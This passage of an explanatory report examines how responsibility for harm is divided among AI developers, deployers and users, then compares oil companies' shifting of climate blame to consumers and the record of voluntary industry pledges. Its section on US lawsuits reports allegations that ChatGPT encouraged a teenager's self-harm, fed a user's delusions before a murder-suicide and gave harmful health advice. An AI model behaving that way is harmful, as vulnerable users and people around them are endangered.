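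Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer's remarks sounded like statements of fact rather than excuses. Responsibility can therefore disappear without anybody trying to avoid it. Each person may do the job the employer has defined, and the employer may have assigned nobody to consider the final user.

The pattern had exceptions. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported that the customer had used its software unethically. One woman's team was asked to track garment workers on video. She noticed that the workers worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and the team neglected the project until the client gave up. Several interviewees worried about their own reputations. A person's place in the chain influences but doesn't fully determine what they feel responsible for.

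The sample was small, and the researchers recruited partly through people they already knew. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, and they record what engineers said rather than what their companies did. But other studies found related attitudes. The developers in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) were committed to preventing harm but still placed the main responsibility on users. From interviews with 71 people who work in the supply chains of large language models, Balayn and Yurrita (2025) found that companies may trust a supplier too much when they know little about the chain or have little power in it.

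Cobbe and colleagues connect these habits with law and commerce. They argue, without new data of their own, that developers design their contracts and services to keep control while avoiding liability. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which few companies keep good enough records for an outsider to find where the failure occurred. Regulators can still act against whoever they can reach. According to the same study, the US communications regulator fined a telephone company, Lingo Telecom, $1 million for carrying AI-generated calls that imitated President Biden's voice.

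### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can be blamed for failures they had limited power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents and the press coverage of them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, maintenance workers accidentally stopped water flow in part of the cooling system. The automatic shutdown worked, but a relief valve then stuck open, and workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted.

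Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment would have kept the incident minor if people had not failed. The operators did make mistakes, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the gauge they relied on misled them. Managers had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money, and had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe that started the accident. Elish argues that the designers and managers had shaped the choices for which the public blamed the operators.

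Requiring a human to check an AI system's output can create the same problem. If a clinic gives a nurse 30 seconds to approve each answer from a medical chatbot, the nurse is formally responsible for errors there is no time to catch. The chatbot's maker and the clinic can both point out that a qualified person approved the answer.

Elish chose accidents that illustrate the idea, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. It isn't inevitable either. In the recent chatbot lawsuits, families and state governments have directed their complaints at the developer. The concept is most useful for asking whether any given "human in the loop" has the information, time and authority to stop the harm.

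### When should users and deployers answer for harm?

Some people use AI to do things they know are wrong, and a developer can't stop all of them without making its product much worse for everyone else. A nurse, a novelist and a person in danger might all ask which drugs are dangerous to combine. The right answer depends on who is asking, and the model often doesn't have that information.

This is the main argument for laws that govern uses rather than models. Rules on medicine, lending and fraud already exist, and the authorities that enforce them understand those settings. A duty on the model itself would apply equally whether the user was a hospital or someone writing a birthday poem. OpenAI's Sam Altman took a related position at a 2025 US Senate hearing. Maitra and colleagues quote him as saying OpenAI wants to give adults "a lot of freedom" and trust them to be responsible.

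The argument fits the sleep app fairly well. Its maker knows that the customers are tired and often take medication, while the developer may not know that the app exists. But if the model gets the same drug interaction wrong in every app that uses it, a law that governed only uses would require each company to find the error and work around it separately, even though none of them could correct the model. Cobbe and colleagues write that problems with one company's technology can spread through other companies' systems.

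Developers also argue that they can't prevent misuse they don't know about. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It said it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor use and close accounts, but once people have downloaded a model with openly published weights, its developer can't see what they do with it or take it back. Cobbe and colleagues found that providers typically ran few checks on who their customers were, and suggested "know your customer" rules like those in banking.

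A suit filed in California in April 2026 alleges that OpenAI saw the danger one of its users posed. According to the complaint, excerpted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), OpenAI's automated system deactivated a man's account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and an employee restored it the next day. The man's former girlfriend says she later told OpenAI that he was using ChatGPT to harass her. The complaint alleges that the company called her report extremely serious but did nothing. These are one side's claims, but if they are accurate, OpenAI had more information about the risk than anyone except the man and his victim.

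Even if more monitoring worked, it would reduce users' privacy. To recognise a dangerous user, a developer has to examine conversations that harmless users expect to be private. A duty to act on warnings the developer already has would reduce privacy much less than a duty to look for every possible misuse.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

One way to divide responsibility is to place it on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea, the "cheapest cost avoider", in his work on accident law in the 1960s and 1970s. The following numbers are invented and could be in thousands of dollars.

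| Precaution | Cost | Expected harm removed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer fixes the model | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| 1,000 users check the answers | 50 | 20 | −30 |

Only the developer's fix is worthwhile. Each user would spend 0.05 on checking to avoid 0.02 of harm, so a sensible user would ignore the warning. If the developer and the users both acted, they would spend 60 to remove at most 80 of harm, and the net gain of at most 20 would be smaller than the gain from the fix alone.

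The developer will make the fix only if it bears enough of the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would spend 10 to save 60. If contracts and the difficulty of suing meant that it paid for only a tenth, the fix would save it 6, and it would do better to leave the model alone. The developer breaks even when it pays for one sixth of the harm, or about 17 per cent, because a sixth of 60 is 10. A developer therefore doesn't need to be liable for all the harm to take a cheap precaution, but a limit on liability can easily push its share too low.

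With different numbers, the duty would fall on someone else. Suppose lawyers could remove 50 of expected harm by looking up the cases a chatbot cites, at a cost of 5, and the developer would have to spend 100 to stop the model from inventing cases. Then the lawyers should do the checking. More than one party can also have a duty. If the sleep app could remove another 15 of harm by blocking questions about medication, at a cost of 3, it should do so even after the developer's fix, and the total net gain would rise from 50 to 62.

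Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for real chatbots. The developer knows most about what a fix would cost but has a reason to exaggerate it. Any estimate should also count the useful answers that a more cautious model would refuse to give. How cheaply a harm could have been prevented doesn't determine who deserves blame. A man who uses a chatbot to stalk someone is guilty even if the developer could have blocked him cheaply, and a court can hold both responsible.

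*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes a broader test, in which each party's responsibility depends on its contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent the harm. The test would keep the business that uses the AI (the deployer) primarily responsible but examine the role of the AI's suppliers more closely. Under all four factors, the developer would be largely responsible for a flaw in the model, and the deployer for a badly chosen use.

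### How the EU divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to three roles. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to companies that build on them. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. System providers sell a finished AI system under their own name, and if the Act classes that system as high-risk, they must test it and manage its risks. Deployers, who use a high-risk system in their work, must follow its instructions, monitor its performance and assign competent people to oversee it. Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

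The Act's labels don't quite match ordinary usage. The sleep app's maker would be a system provider, a clinic that gave the app to patients could be a deployer, and a person using it privately at home has no deployer's duties. The app's classification depends partly on its maker's stated purpose. Under the Act, an app offered as a medical device may count as high-risk, while one presented as a guide to better sleep will probably face far fewer requirements, even though some customers will ask about medicines.

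Cobbe and colleagues criticised a draft of the Act in 2023 because a business that found a new use for an AI system could become responsible for how somebody else had trained and tested it. The business couldn't meet those duties, and they would no longer apply to the developer, which could. The final Act partly addresses this by placing duties directly on model providers. But a business that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one still takes on the system provider's duties. The original provider must help that business by giving it information, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. In a European contract, a ban like OpenAI's on using output to make decisions about credit or jobs could therefore reduce the developer's duties under the law as well as under the contract.

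The AI Act relies on public authorities and fines, and doesn't itself entitle an injured person to compensation. The EU's revised directive on defective products lets that person claim against the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component, which could include a model. Neither maker can use a contract to escape this liability. The directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It comes fairly close to the cheapest-preventer test, since the developer of a faulty model can't simply leave the app company to pay the compensation.

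### Chatbot makers in US courts

US courts are deciding case by case how to divide responsibility between developers and users. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT was a defective product that had encouraged their son to harm himself. In November OpenAI answered that the harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). It pointed out that, under its terms, users must not seek advice about self-harm or rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of information.

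OpenAI also said that the family had quoted the chat logs selectively, and that Raine had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. That evidence is relevant to whether ChatGPT caused his death, but not to whether he broke the rules. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

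American product liability law makes the misuse defence difficult, because it often holds a manufacturer responsible for misuse it could reasonably have foreseen, and a company that bans a use in writing has evidently thought of it. Defendants routinely plead several defences at once, so OpenAI may not rely much on this one. According to Thubron, the company stopped ChatGPT discussing suicide with under-18s as a result of the lawsuit. This suggests it could have reduced the danger for every young user at once, which no parent or teenager could do.

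In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicted that they would raise several unsettled questions, including whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Strict product liability generally applies only to products, and OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service". In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over another teenager's death, a court had treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling was never tested at trial. The coordinated cases may also decide whether the constitutional right to free speech protects a chatbot's output.

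Some of the victims never agreed to any terms. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the suit by Soelberg's estate while the suit over his mother's death continued in a state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge ruled only on procedure, not on who was right. The mother's case will be a good test of how far responsibility can pass from developers to users, because OpenAI can hardly argue that she misused its product or accepted the risk.

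Suits have continued to multiply, and some now concern ordinary medical questions. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits of its own, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

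State governments are important plaintiffs because a state suing to enforce its own consumer laws hasn't agreed to OpenAI's arbitration clause or its ban on class actions, as users have. Most of these cases also concern a chatbot that OpenAI both developed and sold to the public, which makes it harder for the company to blame anyone except the user. These cases will give less guidance on the sleep app, where a developer and an app company could each blame the other.

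### Proposals to change US liability law

Members of Congress have proposed moving responsibility in opposite directions. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from many civil suits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish technical information about the model. That September, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. It would also restrict contract terms between developers and deployers that unreasonably limit the developer's liability to the deployer.

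The Lummis bill makes sense for a lawyer who can easily look up a citation. It makes less sense for a doctor who relies on a model with a hidden flaw, because published documentation won't necessarily reveal the flaw. The Durbin and Hawley bill handles hidden flaws better, but courts would still have to decide when a deployer or user had caused the harm by changing or misusing the system.

In the autumn of 2026, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by AI agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). In October, a House Democrat circulated draft legislation to make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

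Developers have taken different positions on liability. When California considered an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes caused by their negligence, rather than on enforcing detailed precautions before any harm occurred. OpenAI opposed the bill and said that rules on the most capable models should come from the federal government. The governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic's proposal would have let developers choose their own precautions, which they usually know most about. But it would have deterred carelessness only if victims could prove their case and the developer could afford to pay.

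## How did carbon emitters shift responsibility to consumers?

Oil companies encouraged people to see climate change as the result of their household choices. BP advertised a calculator for measuring a family's "carbon footprint", ExxonMobil used newspaper advertisements to present emissions as a consequence of consumer demand, and a lawyer for Chevron made the same argument in court. Until 2020 the major oil companies also refused to count emissions from burning their fuel as their own. There is good evidence of what the companies said but weaker evidence of why they said it, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether such messages weaken support for climate policy.

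Packaging companies had earlier shifted responsibility for litter to consumers in a similar way. Keep America Beautiful, a non-profit that packaging and drinks companies helped to found in 1953, ran a famous television advertisement in 1971 with the slogan "People start pollution. People can stop it." People who litter do bear some responsibility, but the same industries had replaced returnable bottles with disposable ones, and many of the companies opposed laws requiring deposits on bottles. The Harvard study *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) lists tobacco, alcohol, guns and junk food among the other industries that have stressed personal responsibility.

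### BP's carbon footprint campaign

According to Clayton's *Are You a Climate Culprit?*, BP's chief executive, John Browne, launched a $200 million campaign in July 2000 to present the company as moving "beyond petroleum". BP's advertising agency, Ogilvy & Mather, later proposed a calculator for people to estimate their own emissions, and BP's health, safety and environment department supplied the figures. SERC's *Carbon footprint calculator*, an entry in a catalogue of teaching resources, describes a version that asked about the user's home, car travel, flights and recycling, and showed on a graph how each answer changed the total.

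BP's *What on earth is a carbon footprint?* (2004), a print advertisement, told readers that every person has a carbon footprint, and gave washing laundry and driving children to school as examples of what adds to it. BP's *Your carbon footprint* (2006) gave mowing the lawn and vacuuming as examples. Both sent readers to BP's website to measure their household's footprint, learn how to reduce it, and see how BP was reducing its own. They presented BP as another emitter working to reduce its footprint, and didn't mention that it sold the petrol people used to drive their children to school.

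Supran and Oreskes put the cost of BP's "beyond petroleum" campaign at more than $100 million a year from 2004 to 2006. The footprint advertisements were only part of that campaign. Supran said in the WBUR radio programme *How Big Oil helped push the idea of a 'carbon footprint'* (2023) that BP counted almost 250,000 users of its carbon footprint calculator in the first year. The advertisements must have reached many more people.

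The campaign worked well as marketing. It won a gold Effie, a leading advertising award, in 2007. spiked's *BP the dangers of going beyond petroleum* (2010) reports that awareness of BP's brand rose from 4 per cent in 2000 to 67 per cent in 2007. BP's business changed much less. Clayton cites a finding by congressional committee staff that only 2.3 per cent of the company's capital spending between 2010 and 2018 went to low-carbon investments. In 2019 BP launched another campaign, "Know your carbon footprint", with a new calculator.

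### Did BP invent the carbon footprint?

BP did not invent the term "carbon footprint", although people often say it did. The idea comes from the ecological footprint, which William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel developed at the University of British Columbia in the early 1990s. It compares what a person, city or country takes from nature with what nature can regenerate, and carbon is only one part of it. Martin's *Carbon footprint* quotes a BBC vegetarian food magazine from April 1999, which suggested that "an individual or organisation" could erase their carbon footprint by planting trees. So the phrase already applied to individuals about five years before BP's print advertisements.

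The case that BP made the term popular is better. Oxford's dictionary publisher chose it as the UK word of the year for 2007, soon after the campaign's busiest period. According to spiked, Wackernagel said publicity for BP's calculator played an important part in establishing the idea. Clayton adds that Google searches for the phrase barely registered before BP's advertisements and were common by 2008. But Google's figures begin in 2004, so they cover almost no time before the advertisements. Climate change was also getting far more attention for other reasons, including Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006 and a major United Nations scientific assessment in 2007.

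BP told WBUR that it had not popularised the term or carbon calculators, and that campaign groups, governments and news organisations had made calculators popular before it offered one around 2005. Supran called this disingenuous. BP may well be right that others had calculators first, but such an expensive campaign very likely had some effect on how people talked.

BP's motive is less certain. Supran acknowledged that researchers were still looking for an internal document that set out the strategy, but he said the portfolios of people who worked on the advertising showed a goal of focusing attention on individual responsibility. A former account executive told Clayton that BP wanted people to talk about how it was confronting climate change when no other oil company was. BP could have had both aims. A BP spokesperson told Clayton that the company had no documents or staff that could explain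 the decision. Wackernagel said he was shocked that BP had twisted his work to get itself "out of the target zone".

### What ExxonMobil said in public and in private

The evidence about ExxonMobil is more systematic, because researchers can compare what the company told the public with what its staff wrote for one another. Supran and Oreskes collected 180 documents about climate change:

- 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002
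- 72 research papers from 1982 to 2014 with at least one company employee as an author
- 76 advertorials, which are paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles, published in *The New York Times* between 1972 and 2009

Supran and Oreskes used a computer to count the words and short phrases in each set. They then gave each term a frequency score, which is its rate in one set divided by the sum of its rates in both. A score of 0.5 means the two sets used the term equally often. "Fossil fuel", for example, appears 9 times in about 34,000 words of advertorials (2.6 per 10,000) and 144 times in about 70,000 words of internal documents (20.6 per 10,000), so its score for the advertorials is 2.6 ÷ (2.6 + 20.6), or 0.11. A second statistic tested whether each difference was too large to be due to chance, and another program grouped words that tended to occur together. Finally, Supran and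 Oreskes read the advertorials to see what argument the words supported.

The table converts some of their counts into uses per 10,000 words.

| Term | Advertorials | Internal documents | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 6.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Demand | 11.7 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Energy efficiency | 8.8 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Fossil fuel | 2.6 | 20.6 | 5.0 |

In 1978 an Exxon scientist, James Black, told senior managers that burning fossil fuels was the only readily identifiable source that could explain the rise in carbon dioxide. ExxonMobil's advertorials more often attributed emissions to the world's growing need for energy. One from 2007 offered readers "simple steps to consider", such as heating their homes efficiently and checking their household emissions with an online calculator. Another, from 2008, called cars and trucks "opportunities to solve the world's energy and environmental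 challenges".

Some of this difference would probably appear at any company, because newspaper advertisements are written for customers, while scientists' memos describe the chemistry. The comparison also mixes two companies, since nearly half the words in the advertorials come from Mobil, while the internal documents are Exxon's. That doesn't explain the result for "demand", because 32 of its 40 uses come from advertorials published after Exxon and Mobil merged at the end of 1999. But the internal documents stop in 2002 and the advertorials continue to 2009, so changes over time may account for part of the gap.

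ExxonMobil's spokesperson, Casey Norton, attacked the researchers' independence. In Scientific American's *Exxon Mobil's Messaging Shifted Blame for Warming to Consumers*, he called the study part of a litigation strategy and said it used a "discredited methodology". He pointed out that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which also supports groups involved in climate lawsuits, had helped pay for the study, and said that Oreskes was on retainer with Sher Edling, a law firm suing the company. The researchers replied that the firm had no part in their studies. They told Inside Climate News' *From Denial to Ambiguity* that Oreskes had billed it for 3.5 hours in 2017, for checking the history in a legal brief, and had done no work for it since.

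These connections are a good reason to check the study carefully, but they don't change the counts, and Norton doesn't identify any errors in them in the quoted comments. The interpretation is more debatable. Supran and Oreskes accept that consumer demand is a real part of the problem, but they object that the company told the public about little else. They lack comparable internal documents from other oil companies, so they can't show how common this gap between public and private language was.

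### Who emits the carbon in a barrel of oil?

The answer depends on which emissions a company counts. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used accounting standard, sorts them into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions the company releases itself, for example from its refineries. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys, such as electricity. Scope 3 covers everything else, from its suppliers' emissions to those of customers who use what it sells.

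Burning the fuel from one barrel of oil releases roughly 400 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The other figures in this table are round numbers for an imaginary company that extracts, refines and sells the oil.

| Source | Carbon dioxide | Scope for the oil company |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting, refining and transporting the oil | 80 kg | 1 |
| Generating the electricity the company buys | 20 kg | 2 |
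| Customers burning the fuel | 400 kg | 3 |

The company counts 100 of the 500 kilograms, or 20 per cent, if it includes only scopes 1 and 2, and all 500 if it adds scope 3. If it halved its scope 1 and 2 emissions, it could truthfully advertise a 50 per cent cut, although the barrel's total emissions would have fallen by only 10 per cent. Emissions from the school run in BP's 2004 advertisement count towards the family's footprint, but they count towards BP's only if BP includes scope 3.

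According to Supran and Oreskes, all the major oil and gas companies ignored or disavowed responsibility for emissions from the use of their products until 2020, and ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips still did in 2021. There are legitimate reasons to report these emissions, which fall under scope 3, separately. An oil company controls its refinery but not how far its customers drive. If it reports 500 kilograms, including 400 from its customers' exhaust pipes, and the customers report the same 400, the total is 900, though only 500 reached the atmosphere. Double counting doesn't matter if the aim is to see who could reduce the emissions, but it makes the numbers useless for dividing up blame.

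Critics of the industry also sometimes choose which emissions to attribute to it in a way that suits their argument. Clayton cites a finding that 108 fossil fuel and cement producers release nearly 70 per cent of global carbon emissions. Most of those emissions come from other people burning what the producers sold. The figure shows that a few organisations supply most of the fuel, which is useful to a government that wants to regulate supply, but it doesn't show that consumers play only a small part.

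More recent targets can also depend on customers. BP (2025) has one aim for its scope 1 and 2 emissions and another for the average carbon intensity of the energy products it sells, meaning their emissions per unit of energy. A company can lower this average without selling less oil. If it sells 100 units of energy from oil and adds 100 units from wind, the average falls by about half. BP aims to bring its average to net zero by 2050 or sooner, which would also bring the total emissions from these products to net zero. But BP says that reaching this aim will require supportive government policies and "the decarbonization of energy demand", so its success depends partly on what its customers buy.

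### The argument from demand

In 2018 Chevron's lawyer, Theodore Boutrous, defended five oil companies against Californian cities that wanted them to pay for damage from climate change. He argued that economic activity creates demand for energy, and that energy use, rather than oil production, drives emissions. "It's the way people are living their lives," he told the court. The judge dismissed the case and asked whether it would be fair to "place the blame for global warming on those who supplied what we demanded". An appeals court set the dismissal aside in 2020 on a question of jurisdiction, so the case left open whether the argument is a good defence.

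The argument is partly right. Oil does little harm to the climate until somebody burns it, and a company that stops selling may lose its customers to a rival. If rivals replaced six of every ten barrels that a company withheld, withholding ten would reduce consumption by only four. AI developers cite the same collective action problem to explain why they won't pause alone.

But four barrels is more than none, and the argument also assumes that oil companies merely respond to demand. Supran and Oreskes point out that these companies lobbied against climate and clean energy policies, which would have given consumers more alternatives. Someone who needs a car to get to work and can't afford an electric one did not freely choose petrol.

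The defence also depends on what customers knew. Supran and Oreskes compare it with tobacco litigation, in which cigarette makers argued that smokers had knowingly accepted a well-known risk. ExxonMobil stated in a 2001 advertorial that most people acknowledged climate change as a long-term risk, and it could cite such statements to argue that the public had fair warning. Yet in other advertorials from the same period, the company questioned whether humans were causing climate change, and customers who believed those could hardly have accepted the risk knowingly.

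*Discourses of Climate Delay* (Lamb et al., 2020) sorts common arguments for postponing climate action into four groups: those that redirect responsibility, promote solutions that change little, stress the downsides of acting, or treat the problem as hopeless. Individualism, the argument that people should change their own consumption, belongs to the first group. Like the argument from demand, it is persuasive because it contains some truth. It delays action when people use it as a reason not to regulate producers.

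### Did the focus on consumers weaken support for climate policy?

Institutions have used the argument. According to Supran and Oreskes, Yale University refused in 2014 to sell its investments in fossil fuel companies on the grounds that consumption, not production, was the root of the problem. This shows that the idea had influential supporters, but Yale's leaders could have reached that view without an oil company's influence. Experiments test cause and effect better because researchers can show a message to some people and not to others.

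Several experiments suggest that a focus on personal behaviour weakens support for climate policy. Supran and Oreskes cite Palm and colleagues, who found that messages about individual behaviour made people less willing to support candidates who favoured climate action. The messages also reduced people's trust in climate scientists and their willingness to change their own habits. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived*, ran survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. Some first had to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. They were then less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among those who had done more.

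*Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) studied a policy that automatically enrolled households in green energy plans. Across six experiments, people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose this painless alternative. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the alternative would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

Other research suggests the opposite. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) found that focusing people on their own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. *Does Changing a Light Bulb Lead to Changing the World?* (Willis and Schor, 2012) found in US survey data that people who shopped with social or environmental aims were also more politically active. The survey can't show that this kind of shopping causes activism, since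 some people may care more and do both, but it is evidence against the idea that ethical consumers generally feel they have done enough.

These results may be compatible. In the Japanese experiments and the carbon tax experiments, support seems to have fallen because people thought easier measures were already dealing with the problem. A message that presents personal action as one contribution among many might not have this effect. BP's advertisements can be read either way, since they focused on household chores but ended with "It's a start."

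None of these experiments tested BP's or ExxonMobil's advertising. Most measured opinions shortly after a single message, whereas the companies' campaigns ran for years. The campaigns plausibly made regulation a little less popular, but nobody can say by how much, or whether they delayed any particular law.

### Do consumers' choices matter?

Consumers do create demand, and a listener wrote to WBUR that people want heat and hot water and oil companies provide them. Supran agreed that everyone bears some responsibility but thought personal action could have only a limited effect. He noted that global emissions fell by only about 7 per cent during the pandemic, when people changed their behaviour dramatically. He also cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study estimating that even a homeless person in the United States has a carbon footprint of about 8.5 tons a year.

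The pandemic doesn't show everything consumers could do to cut emissions, because people travelled less but mostly kept the same cars and boilers and used electricity from the same power stations. Replacing a petrol car or a gas boiler can reduce emissions for years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, estimates that demand-side measures could cut emissions from sectors such as transport, buildings and food by 40 to 70 per cent by 2050, compared with what would otherwise happen. But this estimate includes new infrastructure and technology as well as changes in habits, and households can't build railways or redesign cities by themselves.

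Purchases can also influence companies. Sarah West of the Stockholm Environment Institute gave Clayton the example of meat alternatives, for which UK demand has grown a good deal. Sean Anderson, an environmental scientist, advised people to spend at least twice as much time supporting climate policies and politicians as they spend on a carbon calculator.

The effect of a consumer's choice depends on where they live and what they already do. Flying may make up most of one person's footprint and none of another's. National Geographic's *What is a carbon footprint* explains that switching to an electric car does much more good in Vermont, where hydropower supplies more than half of the electricity generated, than in West Virginia, where almost all of it comes from coal. A driver in West Virginia can choose an electric car, but the utility and its regulators decide how the electricity is generated.

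## Did voluntary pledges reduce pollution?

Voluntary pledges have rarely led companies to cut pollution much more than they would have anyway. In the best-studied case, the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, members reduced their pollution more slowly than other companies, although the programme seems to have prevented some accidents. Most companies met their climate targets for 2020, but those that missed or dropped them faced almost no consequences, and several oil companies have since abandoned more ambitious goals. The nuclear industry's mutual inspections, which were backed by insurers and a powerful regulator, appear to have worked much better.

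### The selection problem

Members of a voluntary programme may pollute less than other companies for reasons unrelated to the programme. Suppose the two cleanest companies in an industry of four join a programme that requires nothing of them. Better equipment then becomes available, and all four companies cut their emissions by 10 per cent.

| Company | Joins? | Emissions before | Emissions after |
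|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 40 tonnes | 36 tonnes |
| B | Yes | 60 tonnes | 54 tonnes |
| C | No | 100 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
| D | No | 120 tonnes | 108 tonnes |

Members now emit 45 tonnes on average and non-members 99. The programme changed nothing, but its organisers could truthfully say that members pollute less than half as much as non-members.

Comparing each group's improvement solves this version of the problem, because both groups cut by 10 per cent. But companies may also join because they have already planned cuts. If A and B had ordered extra equipment before the programme began and would have cut by 30 per cent anyway, they would improve three times as fast as C and D, even though the programme caused none of their cuts.

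The bias can also run the other way, because a company with a bad record may join to hide among better ones, which economists call adverse selection. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, lists this among the main challenges to industry programmes. To correct for selection, researchers look for something that influenced whether a company joined but did not directly affect its pollution. One candidate is whether the company belonged to the trade association before the association created the programme.

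The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 per cent since 2017. That may be a real improvement, but the figure can't show whether Responsible Care caused it, since other chemical companies may have cut their emissions just as much.

### Responsible Care and toxic emissions

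The Council, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The public mostly didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so those with good records had a reason to want the rest to behave better.

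King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) describes a programme with many requirements and little enforcement. Every member of the association had to adopt its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to reduce waste but not by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

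King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions reports that US factories must file by law. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these companies were members in 1990, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

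Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly from 1990 to 1996. The difference was 0.045 points a year, which is small compared with the standard deviation between companies of 0.8 points but could add up over time. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own record over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

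The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the study period, so King and Lenox also checked whether emissions fell faster after the programme began than in the three years before. The table, calculated from their results, shows how much each group's annual rate of improvement increased.

| Method | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10.8 percentage points | 1.7 percentage points |
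| Companies, each compared with itself | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Plants | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Plants, each compared with itself | 19.3 | 10.7 |

King and Lenox concluded that members were improving no faster than before. The company figures fit that conclusion, but members' plants did begin to improve faster, though they sped up less than other plants. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by directing public attention to companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

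Economists later followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried more thoroughly to correct for selection. They estimated that the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants, while pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year. A company might put less effort into cutting pollution after joining because membership protects it from outside pressure. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that Responsible Care didn't reduce members' toxic emissions in its first decade. The evidence that it increased them is weaker, because it depends more on how well the statistics removed the differences between companies that joined and those that didn't.

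### Accidents and outside audits

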